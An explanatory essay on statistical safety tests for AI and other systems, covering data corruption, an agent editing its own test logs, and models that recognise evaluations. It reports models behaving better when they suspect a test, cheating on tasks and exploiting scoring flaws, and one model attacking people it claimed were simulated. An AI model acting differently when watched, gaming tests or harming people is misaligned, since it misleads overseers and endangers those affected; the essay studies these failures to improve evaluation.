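Even a good measure of harm can give the wrong result if the test data are false. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines algorithms that test a new policy using records from an old one, as in the insulin experiment. It analyzes how much an attacker could improve a bad policy's test result by adding a given number of false records. For several existing algorithms, one false record was enough to badly violate the safety guarantee.

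An attacker is the worst case, but ordinary mistakes can also corrupt data. Ozisik and Thomas mention a study of sepsis treatment whose data came from doctors' handwritten notes. In a busy intensive care unit, such notes may contain the wrong drug or even the wrong patient's name. Deleting every suspicious-looking record would not be safe, because records of rare but real events can look just like false ones.

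They concentrate on the data used for the safety test because false records there defeat the test itself. False records in the candidate set can make the procedure propose bad policies more often, but an intact safety test will still reject most of them.

Their new algorithm limits how much corrupted records can change the result. The guarantee holds as long as the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records. They demonstrated the algorithm on a simple grid game and a simulation of diabetes treatment. The user can't work out this upper limit from the test data and has to base it on knowledge of how the records were collected and stored.

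A test that counts violations is much less sensitive to false results, because each one changes the count by at most one. If up to five results could be false, the developer can assume that all five were violations. It then needs about 1,050 clean tests instead of 299 to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence. This allowance works for clerical errors or a careless contractor, but not if an AI agent can edit the log of its own test, because the agent could change any number of results.

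### Models that recognise tests

A model can affect the result of a safety test without altering the records if it behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test.

A model can recognise a test only because test situations differ from real ones. It can respond only to its input, so if test inputs came from exactly the same distribution as inputs in use, the guarantee would hold even for a model that behaved differently when an input looked like a test. In practice, a test may contain an invented company with no history, or a temptation that seems too convenient. Such details would not affect how most software behaves, but if a model looks for signs of a test, whether it misbehaves can depend on them.

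Suppose a model recognises every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 20% of real situations. It will pass whether it is given 299 tests or 3 million. The confidence bound is correct for test situations, and more tests only make it more precise for those situations. An ambiguity set does not help either, because the total variation distance between recognisable tests and real use is 100%.

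Partial recognition is less damaging. If the model recognises 96% of tests and still misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, it has a 9% chance of passing 299 tests, which is above the 5% limit set by δ. The developer could restore the 1% limit by running about 7,500 tests without a failure, but would have to know that the model had failed to recognise at least 4% of them and that these were otherwise typical.

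Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of those cases, and a model that is equally suspicious in real use might behave as well there as it does in tests.

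### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Anthropic's investigation suggests that Mythos 5.2 often acts differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the model's internal activity during audits. In 43% of the transcripts, an automated judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A developer would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a safety test's results.

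In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. As expected, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate of cheating, from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

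Fable 5.2 also cheated on only about 10% of attempts across a wider set of such tasks, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But it exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and the added line was tried in only one environment. Still, they illustrate how a low rate of cheating in obvious traps could be misleading about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

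Models can also behave worse in safety evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct, and worsened them if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps.

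Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model more willing to do harm. In replications of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its stated belief about being in a test was a poor guide to what it would do. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

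If a model behaves worse in tests than in use, the safety test is too strict, and the developer may reject a model that would have been safe. The guarantee still holds, because it only requires that the model be no safer in the test than in use. But there is evidence of models behaving both worse and better in tests than in use, and it comes from different models and different kinds of harm. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model's test will be too strict rather than too lenient.

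### Making tests more like use

The most direct remedy is to measure the gap, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track. If a developer knows that a model misbehaves at most two percentage points more often in use than in tests, it can add two points to the upper confidence bound. But measuring the gap requires data from real use, so the developer has to release the model to at least some people first. The measurement also may not apply to the next model, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 suggests.

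A developer can also take the safety set from recorded requests instead of inventing test prompts. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the recorded request can be identical to what the model would see in use, so it contains no clue that it is part of a test. This is harder with an agent, because what the agent sees at each step depends on what it did before, and a recording contains only the results of an earlier system's actions. The developer has to simulate the websites, files and people that the new agent might encounter, and any flaw in the simulation could reveal the test.

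Even perfect recordings of requests contain nothing from after the day of the test, so a model that misbehaved only after reading about some future event would pass.

### Well-defined harms in simpler systems

None of these problems affects the grade predictor much. It receives nine exam scores, which don't indicate whether they are part of the safety test. University records show how well each student did, so the developer can measure the difference between men's and women's average prediction errors without a learned judge. People may disagree about whether this is the right definition of fairness, but it is clear what the guarantee covers.

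The insulin rule also cannot detect a test, because it only calculates a dose from blood sugar and carbohydrates, and the harm is easy to measure with a blood sugar meter. Still, the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of Ozisik and Thomas's paper recommended warning readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's safety requirements, and that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight. The experiment in which a limit on low blood sugar led to more high blood sugar supports that warning.

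The defence of the guarantee is convincing for such systems because the user can state the harm precisely, the algorithm cannot detect the test and behave differently during it, and people can check the remaining assumptions against records.

Some uses of language models are similar. A company might use one to sort customers' emails, and require that at most one reply in a thousand reveal another customer's card number. A program can check replies for card numbers, and the company can test the model on recorded emails, exactly as it would receive them in use. About 3,000 replies with no such leak would support the limit with 95% confidence, provided that future emails resemble the recorded ones.

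The defence is much weaker for a capable agent that works for hours and could do harm in ways nobody can list. Passing a safety test does not justify the stated δ if the agent may have recognised the test. A developer can still use the test to reject an agent, and should not excuse a failure because the agent said it thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation might be simulated.
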